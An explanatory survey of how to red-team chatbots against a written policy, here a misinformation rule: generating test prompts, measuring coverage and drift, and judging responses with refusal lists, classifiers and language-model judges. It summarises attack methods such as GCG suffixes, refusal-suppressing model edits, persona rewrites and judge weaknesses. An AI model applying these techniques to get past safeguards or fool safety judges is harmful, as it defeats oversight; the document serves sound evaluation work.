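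*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, writes a taxonomy and a scoring framework before testing, because two reviewers without a framework can disagree about whether the same conversation is a problem. In a dual-use field like cybersecurity, a conversation's topic is a poor guide to whether it is a problem, since an explanation of how ransomware works and a working piece of ransomware are on the same topic, but only the working ransomware can lock a hospital's files.

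Scale AI's graders score the request before reading the response, because how dangerous the response is can affect whether an ambiguous request looks malicious. They then score the response separately, based on how much closer it brought the user to causing harm. To judge this, they ask what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets working code only has to find a target, while a user who gets an explanation also has to write the code.

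The two scores determine severity, which runs from P0 (critical) through P1 (high) to P2 (medium). Giving a user a working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. The company also writes four versions of each topic to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, which helps the company detect over-refusal. Oathout and colleagues explain the reasons for the method, but they don't report how often graders using it agree, which weakens the evidence that it works.

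The same approach would help with the misinformation policy. A chatbot violates the second draft if it gives the wrong polling place by mistake or writes a fake notice aimed at a particular neighbourhood. The evaluator could rate the mistake as medium severity and the fake notice as critical.

For other people to rely on the results, they also need to accept the policy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* criticises earlier jailbreak benchmarks for using definitions of harm written for the attack study itself, because the results are then only as credible as those definitions. It instead uses a standard that a group of organisations developed for a separate safety benchmark. But even a shared standard may be unsettled in some categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which bases its categories on the MLCommons taxonomy,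 leaves out elections and disinformation because that part of the standard "remains unstable".

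## Producing test prompts from a policy

A policy doesn't include test prompts, so the evaluator has to choose which requests to send from the thousands that could lead a chatbot to break her misinformation rule. She can have people or a language model write them. Either way, her results apply only to the parts of the rule that the prompts test.

### Instructions for human testers

People who choose their own attacks tend to return to familiar subjects and to whatever worked last time. To counter this, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gave testers new instructions for each conversation. The instructions assigned one rule to break, as Sparrow's did, and set how aggressively to push (low, medium or high) and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a group, such as Black women, that testers should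 try to get the model to target. A program filled in these settings at random. Testers chose their own topic before they started.

In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a company's unreleased or in-house model, averaging about 16 turns each. Two other people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations before giving a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings.

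The raters' explanations showed which words in the rules were unclear. For example, raters disagreed about whether a story that depicts a stereotype "promotes" it. One rater thought a story that cast one politician as a hero and another as a monster might be acceptable because it was so far-fetched. An evaluator can use explanations like these to reword a rule before the next round.

To examine coverage, Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations into 20 clusters by subject. The conversations came from STAR and two less structured red-teaming projects: the Anthropic study by Ganguli and colleagues and a public contest at the DEF CON security conference. The paper's text describes STAR's clustering as low, but a figure caption describes it as similar to the other projects'. The published counts fit the caption better. STAR's three largest clusters held 56% of its conversations, compared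 with 52% for the Anthropic study and 43% for the contest.

STAR gave the researchers more control over the topics of conversations. Its largest clusters were about gender stereotypes, racism and medicine, in line with the instructions. But this control also limits what testers find. The researchers also included conversations that real users had flagged for bad behaviour by a model, and 30% of these fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with only 1% of STAR's conversations.

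Assigning groups at random also made it possible to compare them. The model was not significantly more likely to produce stereotypes about any one race or gender, but it was more likely to produce them about women of colour than about white men. Testers who belonged to the targeted group got the model to break the assigned rule about as often as other testers did (26% against 29%, not a significant difference). Belonging to the group made more difference to ratings, with raters from the targeted group finding violations of the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations and other raters in 41%.

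The testing took 1,614 hours, and the rating took about as long. Weidinger and colleagues used at most five settings because people can keep only a limited number of instructions in mind. A language model can handle more and works much faster.

### Having a model write the prompts

The simplest method is to have a model write prompts from the policy and a description of the system under test. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) used this method to produce 25 prompts for each of ten policies. It is quick, but the model selects which parts of each policy to test.

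In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) split the work into steps so that people can make that decision. They demonstrated this with an imaginary writing tool that had users around the world and a policy against helping with dangerous or illegal activities. They first chose to vary the activity, the text format and the region between prompts. A language model listed possible values for each, such as credit card fraud, a press release and Southern Europe. Developers are then meant to remove unsuitable values and decide how many prompts each remaining value should get. Next, the model wrote prompts that each combined an activity, a format and a region, and labelled each prompt with its values. Reviewers can count these labels to see what the set covers.

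The evaluator could plan a test of her misinformation rule in the same way:

| What varies | Where it comes from | Illustrative values |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The policy | Lost vote, lost money, physical harm |
| Topic | A model's suggestions, edited by a person | Five for each harm, such as polling places, refunds and flood warnings |
| Format | What people use the chatbot to write | Public notice, news article, social media post, email |
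| Region | Where its users live | Ten countries |

This gives 15 × 4 × 10, or 600, combinations. The plan also makes omissions easier to notice. If the list of topics left out flood warnings, a reviewer could see that before the test.

AART's demonstration produced 3,269 prompts. About 41% contained the name of a listed region, compared with less than 3% in each of four older datasets. However, the researchers searched for the same region names they had given the model, so the higher share mostly confirms that the model followed its instructions.

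*Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from software testing. Its system, POLARIS, splits each policy into single prohibitions, so a ban on distributing drugs or firearms becomes two rules. It rewrites each rule as a logical statement about who does what to what, links the statements in a network, and has a model turn paths through the network into prompts. Each prompt stays linked to its rule, so an evaluator can find rules that have no prompts. POLARIS produced at least one prompt for every rule in 13 policy documents, while HarmBench covered 77% of the rules in OpenAI's policy. However, a rule counts as covered even if it has only one prompt, which tests it very lightly. The system wrote 28,660 prompts in about five hours for $70.52.

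Hu and colleagues plan much less in advance. A model reads a policy and proposes thousands of prompts. A small target model answers each one several times, and the program keeps only the prompts that lead to a violation every time. This removes prompts that worked once by luck. But the remaining prompts can't show how often the small model fails, because the program chose them for making it fail. The filter also keeps prompts whose harmless answers the judge consistently mistakes for violations.

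The generator's successful prompts covered an average of 196 distinct topics per policy, in samples of up to 1,000 prompts. When Hu and colleagues told the generator to avoid the topics of earlier successes, the number rose to 225, but the average success rate fell from 21.1% to 16.3%. An evaluator who only wants a high success rate therefore has a reason to reuse topics.

### Using personas for variety

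Many automated methods rewrite example prompts, so the results tend to resemble the originals. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) starts from personas instead. A persona is a short description of a person, such as a pharmacist or an engineer, and a model writes harmful requests from that person's point of view. A classifier scores each request by predicting how many of six small models would give a harmful response, and the model that wrote the requests revises those with low scores.

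Diao and colleagues measured variety by how much the prompts differed in meaning, with higher scores meaning more variety. AutoRed's two sets scored 0.80 and 0.83, while five methods that start from examples scored between 0.29 and 0.67. The comparison somewhat favors AutoRed, because some of those methods are designed to disguise a given request rather than invent a new one. The personas used for the harder set were also less varied than the score suggests, with about 55% of them in healthcare, construction or manufacturing.

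In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) keep the example prompts and add personas to them. They had a model repeatedly rewrite up to 150 HarmBench prompts with no persona, one fixed persona, or personas the model generated to suit each prompt. Their variety score depends on how few words the prompts share, so it can't be compared with AutoRed's.

| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety |
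|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 |

All four fixed personas reduced variety, probably because prompts written for the same character share a vocabulary. Generating new personas avoided this, but the improvement over using no personas was small. The historical revisionist persona had the highest success rate and nearly the lowest variety. Deng and colleagues also warn that the personas can be stereotypical and don't capture people's real experience. Recruiting stay-at-home mothers, as a study like STAR could, would be much better than having a model imitate how they write.

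### How generated prompts go wrong

A generated prompt drifts when it no longer tests the rule it was written for. Lu and colleagues found that 88.9% of prompts stayed within the policy when a model worked from the raw text, and 92.9% did when it worked from their logical version of that text. Even at the higher rate, about 2,000 prompts in a set of 28,660 would drift.

Drift can begin before the model writes any prompts. For their demonstration, Radharapu and colleagues deliberately left the model's list of dangerous activities unedited, and it included circuses, landfills and horse racing. In a sample of 120 prompts, 99.2% referred to the intended activity, but a prompt about landfills can do that without testing the policy. To catch this kind of drift, a reviewer has to compare the prompts with the policy itself, not just with the list.

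Some prompts are on topic but ask for nothing harmful. AART's prompts included one from a reporter who wanted help with a press release about a local arson and one from a scholar documenting hate crimes against the Oromo people of Ethiopia. The instructions told the model to explain why each prompt was harmful, so it had to give a reason even when there wasn't a good one. POLARIS has a similar problem. One of its examples asks how an analyst working from home can get a salary report when his VPN is down, which could easily be an ordinary IT question.

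Mislabelled prompts tend to raise the attack success rate on a fixed list, but in a policy-based test they should lower it, because a harmless answer doesn't break the policy. If 111 of 1,000 prompts have drifted from the policy and a model breaks it on 5% of the other 889, the measured rate is about 4.4%. That error is small, but it could be much larger for some policies than for others, and a judge that reacts to an alarming prompt could raise the rate again.

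It can also be hard to distinguish a harmless prompt from a well-disguised harmful one. Diao and colleagues asked models whether AutoRed's harder prompts might lead to unsafe output. A DeepSeek model flagged only 8% of them, but nearly all of StrongREJECT's. When it answered AutoRed's prompts, the judge classed 84% of its responses as harmful. The researchers conclude that the prompts hide their danger well, but some may be legitimate technical questions, and the judge may have been too strict. Reading the prompts and responses would show how far each explanation is true.

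Clustering, where many prompts concern a few topics, is easier to detect because the evaluator can count the prompts on each topic. In AART's demonstration, five of the 26 listed regions accounted for 53.4% of all region mentions. One of the five was Micronesia, which has a very small population. The list of activities was also uneven, with seven of its 70 entries about drugs and separate entries for "kidnapping" and "kidnappings". The generator ran twice for every entry, so drugs and kidnapping got extra prompts without anyone deciding that they should.

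An average variety score can miss clustering, as AutoRed's personas suggest, so the evaluator should also count prompts by topic. If some topics have too few, she can set a minimum for each. She can also give the generator outside material, as Deniz and colleagues did with incident reports and existing red-teaming prompts. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tests chatbots against an organisation's own rules, balances its set by type of failure. Some prompts test whether the chatbot gives out forbidden content, and others test whether it withholds allowed content or misjudges the boundary between the two.

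Gaps caused by the generating model are harder to see, because the set doesn't show which prompts the model failed to produce. Hu and colleagues counted a policy as covered if more than 10% of the proposed prompts succeeded, and their generator covered nine of Llama Guard's 14 policies. The low success rates on the other five could have meant that the target model was safe or that the generator was weak. After the researchers trained the generator on its successes under the nine covered policies, it also passed the threshold on four of the other five. The target model had not changed, so its earlier low failure rates on those four were partly due to a weak generator.

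Changing the generator can also change which subjects a test covers. When Lu and colleagues kept the same policies but replaced a small Llama model with a larger one from OpenAI, coverage of HarmBench fell from 93% to 80% by their similarity measure, while more of the new prompts were unlike anything in HarmBench. Evaluators can use several models to reduce their dependence on any one. That dependence matters most when a single model does every job. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the prompts, answer them and judge the answers, so if GPT-4o didn't recognise some kind of harm, the test could miss it at every stage.

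Models asked to write harmful prompts can also refuse. Refusals are likely to be most common for the gravest harms, so those categories may end up with the fewest or mildest prompts. Researchers often avoid this by choosing a model that rarely refuses. Diao and colleagues used one with relatively weak safety training, and Lu and colleagues used a version of Llama modified to remove its restrictions. *SafePyramid* (2026) used Grok 4.1 to write its conversations, partly because the model completed so many sensitive requests. Diao and colleagues expect suitable models to become harder to find as safety training improves. Whichever model they use, evaluators should record how many prompts they requested and received in each category.

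### Checking a sample by hand

For each prompt in a sample, a reviewer should record which rule it is meant to test and whether a plausible answer could break that rule. The reviewer should also note the topic, whether a real user might send the prompt, and whether it nearly repeats another. For the misinformation rule, part of the record might look like this:

| Request, in outline | Could a direct answer break the rule? | Reviewer's note |
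|---|---|---|
| A notice giving voters in a real town the wrong polling place | Yes | Keep |
| The same notice for the next town | Yes | Near-duplicate |
| An opinion column against a new bypass | Unlikely | Drifted: asks for an opinion, not a false claim |
| A leaflet correcting a rumour about the voting date | No | Harmless: the rule permits corrections |
| A satirical column announcing votes by text message | Perhaps | Borderline: check the rule on satire |

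The harmless leaflet can still be useful in a test of over-refusal, as long as the evaluator changes its label.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates test scenarios for AI agents, offers a good procedure for the check. Two people independently reviewed every sampled scenario, using the same written definitions and examples. People labelled the agents' behaviour without seeing the automated judge's verdict. An evaluator should keep both reviewers' original answers and reasons, even if they later agree on a label, because repeated disagreement about one word usually means the policy needs rewriting.

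The record should also include how she drew the sample. Radharapu and colleagues rated 92.5% of a 120-prompt sample as good, but they had chosen some prompts that contained certain keywords and some that didn't, so the figure may not hold for the whole set. Even in a random sample of 120, nine bad prompts would be consistent with a true share of about 4% to 14%. If the 120 were split evenly among 14 policies, each would have only eight or nine, which is enough to notice that a policy's prompts are mostly useless but not to compare error rates between policies.

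## Judging whether a response is harmful

After the target model answers the prompts, the evaluator scores each response as 1 or 0. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a safety classifier, 35 used a language model with written instructions, 14 searched for refusal phrases and only 13 used people. Some papers used more than one method. These methods measure different things, so they can give the same response different scores even when none is wrong.

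### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches the response for phrases that signal a refusal. Wan and colleagues used a 37-entry list from Zou and colleagues, which includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the entries. This method checks only whether the model refused, and it can get that wrong. The word "never" is on the list, so a fake restaurant review that ends "I will never eat here again" counts as a refusal. An answer about an unrelated topic counts as a success if it contains none of the entries.

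A safety classifier is trained on labelled examples to recognise harmful text. Its verdicts depend on what it was trained to detect and how much of the exchange it receives. Llama Guard 3 receives both the request and the response and checks whether the text is unsafe, while OpenAI's Moderation service scored the response alone. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the response is an unambiguous instance of the listed behaviour. Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier for toxic language, but dropped it after it flagged only three of 1,040 responses. A human annotator had counted none of those three as a success. Most of the responses that were counted as successes gave harmful instructions without toxic wording.

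When a prompted language model is the judge, the prompt determines what it judges. One prompt in the study is little more than an instruction to rate how harmful a text is from 1 to 5. Another excludes vague or very short responses and those that merely discuss the behaviour, and it counts a request for a program as successful only if the response contains code.

People can apply any of these standards, but only as far as they can check the facts. Wan and colleagues found that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. An evaluator testing for misinformation should therefore give human judges the correct facts, as she would an automated judge.

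### Compliance and consequence

Much of the disagreement between judges comes from confusing instruction compliance (whether the model did what the request asked) with harmful consequence (whether the output could cause harm). A malicious program that doesn't run complies with the request but may harm nobody. If a user asks for a leaflet about an election and the chatbot gives the wrong date, the response could cause someone to miss the vote even though the request was harmless.

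Whether a model complied with a harmful request is usually easier to judge than the consequences of its response, because nobody has to work out whether instructions for a weapon would succeed. Compliance also shows whether the model will help with such requests, which matters if a more capable successor is likely to behave the same way. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), for example, bases its method of judging jailbreaks on the question in its title. Consequences are closer to what most people mean by harm, but judging them involves predicting what readers would believe or do.

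Wan and colleagues combined the two according to the severity of the request. For requests about weapons, hacking or serious violence, a response succeeds if the model agrees and provides steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, defamation or insults, the response must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes and clearly labelled fiction don't count. Off-topic answers fail in both groups. For example, an annotator marked a response as a failure because the model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a sauce recipe.

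Under this rule, the evaluator should give the headline about the pizza-powered Tesla a 0, because it couldn't plausibly mislead anyone. The second draft of her misinformation policy gives the same answer. A search for refusal phrases would give it a 1 because the chatbot never refused, and any judge that checks only whether the chatbot wrote fake news might do the same.

The automated judges disagreed about a similar response from the experiment. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the language-model judges treated it as parody. None of these verdicts depended on whether a reader might believe the story.

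The severity rule and the evaluator's policy sometimes conflict. A notice that gives the wrong polling place, followed by a note that it is false, could pass as clearly labelled fiction under the rule. Her policy forbids it because the user can delete the note. She can adopt the general approach of Wan and colleagues, but she has to decide for herself whether a label makes a believable falsehood safe.

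### Eight judges and the same responses

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having different judges assess the same responses. They ran two attacks on two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with all 520 AdvBench behaviours, which produced 2,080 responses. One attack, GCG, adds text to the prompt, and the other alters the model to suppress refusals. The first author then labelled the 1,040 GCG responses without seeing the automated verdicts, and counted 48 as successes.

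The researchers measured agreement with these labels using Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss's kappa but compares only two judges:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one labels responses harmful.

| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Kappa |
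|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
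| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The lowest and highest success rates, 1.9% and 7.7%, come from the same 520 Llama 3 responses.

Kappa is more useful here than simple agreement. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the annotator on 960 of the 1,040 responses (92.3%). But both called nearly everything harmless, so they would have agreed on about 90.3% by chance, and kappa is only 0.21. A judge that called every response harmless would have agreed with the annotator 95.4% of the time and had a kappa of 0.

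A judge's errors can also cancel out, so comparing only its overall success rate with an annotator's can hide them. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale counted 4.6% of the responses as successes, the same as the annotator's rate, but it missed a third of the real successes and raised an equal number of false alarms.

All eight judges rejected 918 of the responses and accepted ten. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. Their agreement was mostly about plain refusals, so the result depends largely on responses they disagreed about.

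Which model looked weaker also depended on the judge. The annotator found little difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and six of the eight judges put them within a percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2. Only the second gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

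Both gaps came largely from the judges' errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, and 14 of those were responses to misinformation requests, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A refusal that names the weapon can trigger a judge that is given only the response. OpenAI Moderation also has no misinformation category, so it was unsuitable for that part of the test.

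Turning a scale into a yes or no also requires choosing a cutoff. When a score of at least 3 out of 5 counted as a success, the 1–5 judge gave a success rate of 4.6%. When only a 5 counted, as in some of the reviewed papers, the rate fell to 1.3% and kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.31. The 0–10 judge's results hardly changed with the cutoff because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10.

With every judge, the attack that alters the model had a success rate between 58 and 91 percentage points higher than GCG's. The choice of judge matters most when models or attacks have similar success rates.

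The study's labels come from one person, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round of 520 responses, so a kappa of 0.81 shows close agreement only with her standard. Ganguli and colleagues found that reviewers often disagree about such verdicts. There were only 48 successes, so changing a few labels would noticeably change the table. The prompts were in English and came from one list, both target models are old, and GPT-4o was the only model used to run the four judging prompts. Those prompts differed in several ways, so the higher kappa for the yes-or-no judge with criteria can't be attributed to the criteria alone. The researchers also left the list of hazard categories out of Llama Guard 3's instructions, which may have changed its results.

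### How judge errors change the success rate

The effect of a judge's errors follows from two numbers. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly counts as harmful. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. Let $a$ be the true share of harmful responses under the evaluator's success criterion. The judge flags a share $\text{TPR} \times a$ of all responses correctly. The remaining $1-a$ are harmless, and it flags a share FPR of those by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues add the two parts to get the expected attack success rate:

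$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

Llama Guard 3 flagged 45 of the 48 successes in the table above, a TPR of about 0.94, and wrongly flagged 20 of the 992 harmless responses, an FPR of about 0.02. With $a$ at 4.6%, the formula gives 6.25%, which matches the judge's rate over both models.

Two models can be equally unsafe and still get different scores if the judge makes different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each model's responses are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both:

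| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

Model B looks 14 points worse only because the judge correctly flags more of its harmful responses and mistakenly flags more of its harmless ones. The same arithmetic applies when two judges score one model, so a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to interpret its results.

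False alarms matter most when a model rarely fails. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 0.5% of the time, and the judge has Llama Guard 3's error rates from the experiment. The measured attack success rate would then be about 2.5% on average, and four-fifths of the apparent successes would be false alarms. Even if the model never failed, the measured rate would be 2%.

Judges make different errors on different models. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, for harmful behaviour, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of responses could also raise, by up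 to 24 percentage points, the share of harmful responses that a judge missed.

If the evaluator knows the error rates, she can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. In the terms used here, it is:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

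For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for model B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. Both come to 0.5, the true rate.

To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses that the judge has also scored, and this sample adds its own uncertainty. For a judge with a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3 and a measured rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 labelled responses to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, however many responses the judge scores. Because this judge's FPR is 0.3, the measured rate would also be 30% for a model that never failed.

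*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can become unstable with a small labelled sample, and that a sample shared between models can mislead if the judge's errors differ between them. For example, the HarmBench classifier's figures were 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. Correcting both with the classifier's average error rates gives about 6.9% and 2.4%, which widens the gap from 2.5 points to 4.5, even though the annotator found Llama 3 slightly more vulnerable. The evaluator therefore needs a labelled sample from each model she compares.

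Judges do worst on responses that are neither plain refusals nor plain compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on the results of five attacks on four open models. People labelled only the 6,642 responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT's, had already flagged. They found 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful, and the rest were false alarms. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts for each request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. On a smaller set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

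That result doesn't measure a judge's accuracy on an ordinary batch of responses, because the selection removed most of the refusals that judges handle easily. It does show that one flagged response proves little when an attacker has kept trying until the judge flagged something. The labellers also scored compliance rather than whether the content would work, and they counted partial help with heavy caveats as harmful. A standard based on consequences would probably have classed even more of the flagged responses as not harmful.

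*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses the judge missed. The paper also offers a set of behaviours that judges score more consistently. Using this set would make results more reliable but could leave out subtle harms, such as propaganda, that are difficult for judges to score.

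### Judges that read a policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that traditional classifiers learn a definition of harm from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the policy behind the labels. Changing the policy therefore requires new labels and more training. Llama Guard already takes its policy as part of its instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, accepts any written policy from a developer and also reasons about how it applies to the content before giving a verdict.

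This suits an evaluator who has written her own misinformation rule and has few labelled examples. She can also read the model's reasoning to see which words in the rule caused trouble. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the rule. It also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning about every item takes a lot of time and computing power.

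The larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public datasets. F1 combines the share of violations that a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On an internal test with several policies at once, the larger model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. These figures are much lower partly because OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. A judge that was right on each of five policies 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

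*SafePyramid* separates the difficulty of reading a long policy from the difficulty of applying each rule. Its test has 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy. The simplest has about 16 independent rules. The next has about 29, some of which create exceptions or extra conditions. The hardest has about 33, written in terms of invented concepts so that a judge can't rely on prior knowledge of safety. The judge must name exactly the rules the conversation breaks. Some judges read the whole policy at once, and others read one rule at a time with any related rules.

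| Judge | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The percentages are the shares of conversations for which the judge identified exactly which rules were broken. When the rules had exceptions, the smaller model did much better judging one rule at a time. This takes more computation because the judge has to run once for every rule, but an evaluator with a long policy and a small judge should still do it.

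A judge can score this low and still be right about most individual rules. If errors were independent, a judge that was right about 96% of individual rules would name the exact set for only about 52% of the 16-rule policies and 31% of the 29-rule ones, slightly below GPT-5.5's scores. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a response breaks one misinformation rule has an easier task. The answers counted as correct came from a vote of other language models. Experts agreed with over 90% of the sample they checked, so a few of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in those answers.

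The evaluator can learn more from the kinds of mistake judges make than from the totals. On independent rules, judges often matched words without checking who was speaking or whether the chatbot agreed. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had attributed to someone else, or rejected, as the chatbot's own. An article that corrects a false voting date could easily be misjudged this way, so the evaluator should include some articles like it in the sample she uses to check the judge. On rules with exceptions, judges tended to apply an exception because a phrase resembled it, and missed the context that ruled it out. GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of the conversations when it read the whole policy. *SafePyramid* leaves refusals out of its scores, but an evaluator can't ignore them, because they may be most common for the worst responses.

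Newer judges do well on tests that resemble their training. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained models to check the actions of AI agents against policies of up to 100 rules. Their training data included pairs in which the action stayed the same while a permission changed, so that the verdict had to follow the policy. They compared their largest model with DynaGuard, an earlier judge of the same kind, and with GPT-5.2:

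| Judge | Accuracy on AdaGuard's test | Accuracy on DynaGuard's test |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each specialised model beat the other on the test made by its own developers, so a judge may not match its published accuracy when an evaluator applies a new policy. AdaGuard-8B identified the full set of broken rules in 77.1% of the examples from its own test and 70.7% of those from DynaGuard's.

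Accuracy again hides false positives, which matter most when few responses are harmful. On AdaGuard's test, where half the examples were violations, GPT-5.2 caught 93.8% of the violations but also flagged about 42% of the compliant examples, while AdaGuard-8B caught 82.2% and flagged about 3%. If those error rates held in a red-teaming test where 5% of responses were harmful, the measured attack success rate would be about 44% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and about 7% with AdaGuard-8B.

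A judge may also receive a policy without using it. *LPG* (2026) describes a way to check this by removing only the rule that a response breaks and seeing whether the verdict changes to "safe". Another check is to shuffle the rules, which should not change the verdict. When the researchers shuffled the rules for a small Qwen model, its verdict stayed the same only about 80% of the time, or 89% when it reasoned first. Its accuracy changed by less than three points, so most of the instability would not have been visible from accuracy alone. The evaluator can run both checks on her own policy before she relies on a judge to apply it.

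### When people disagree

All these corrections and checks treat human labels as the right answer, but people disagree too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes: raters may misunderstand the task, the policy may be unclear, or raters may hold different values. Better training and quality control can fix a misunderstanding, and a clearer rule can fix an unclear policy. If raters disagree because their values differ, someone has to decide whose judgment to use.

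Oesterling and colleagues looked for the cause in the labels, because people often can't explain their own judgements accurately. They used a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. For each rater, they fitted a small set of rules that predicted that person's labels from features of the conversation, such as the chatbot changing the subject. They compared these rules with a set fitted to safety experts' labels.

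Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. The instructions asked about the chatbot's reply, so this was an error. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had called such replies safe, but the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was acceptable, so their objection was reasonable. Some also objected when the chatbot asked friendly follow-up questions that invited more talk about a harmful topic.

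Raters' judgments also differed by age and education. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters more often accepted it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education called this unsafe, perhaps because it could pass for medical advice, while those with a high school education or less called it safe. Both cases bear on misinformation. The first depends on how firmly a chatbot should correct a false belief, and the second on how much harm a casual tip could do.

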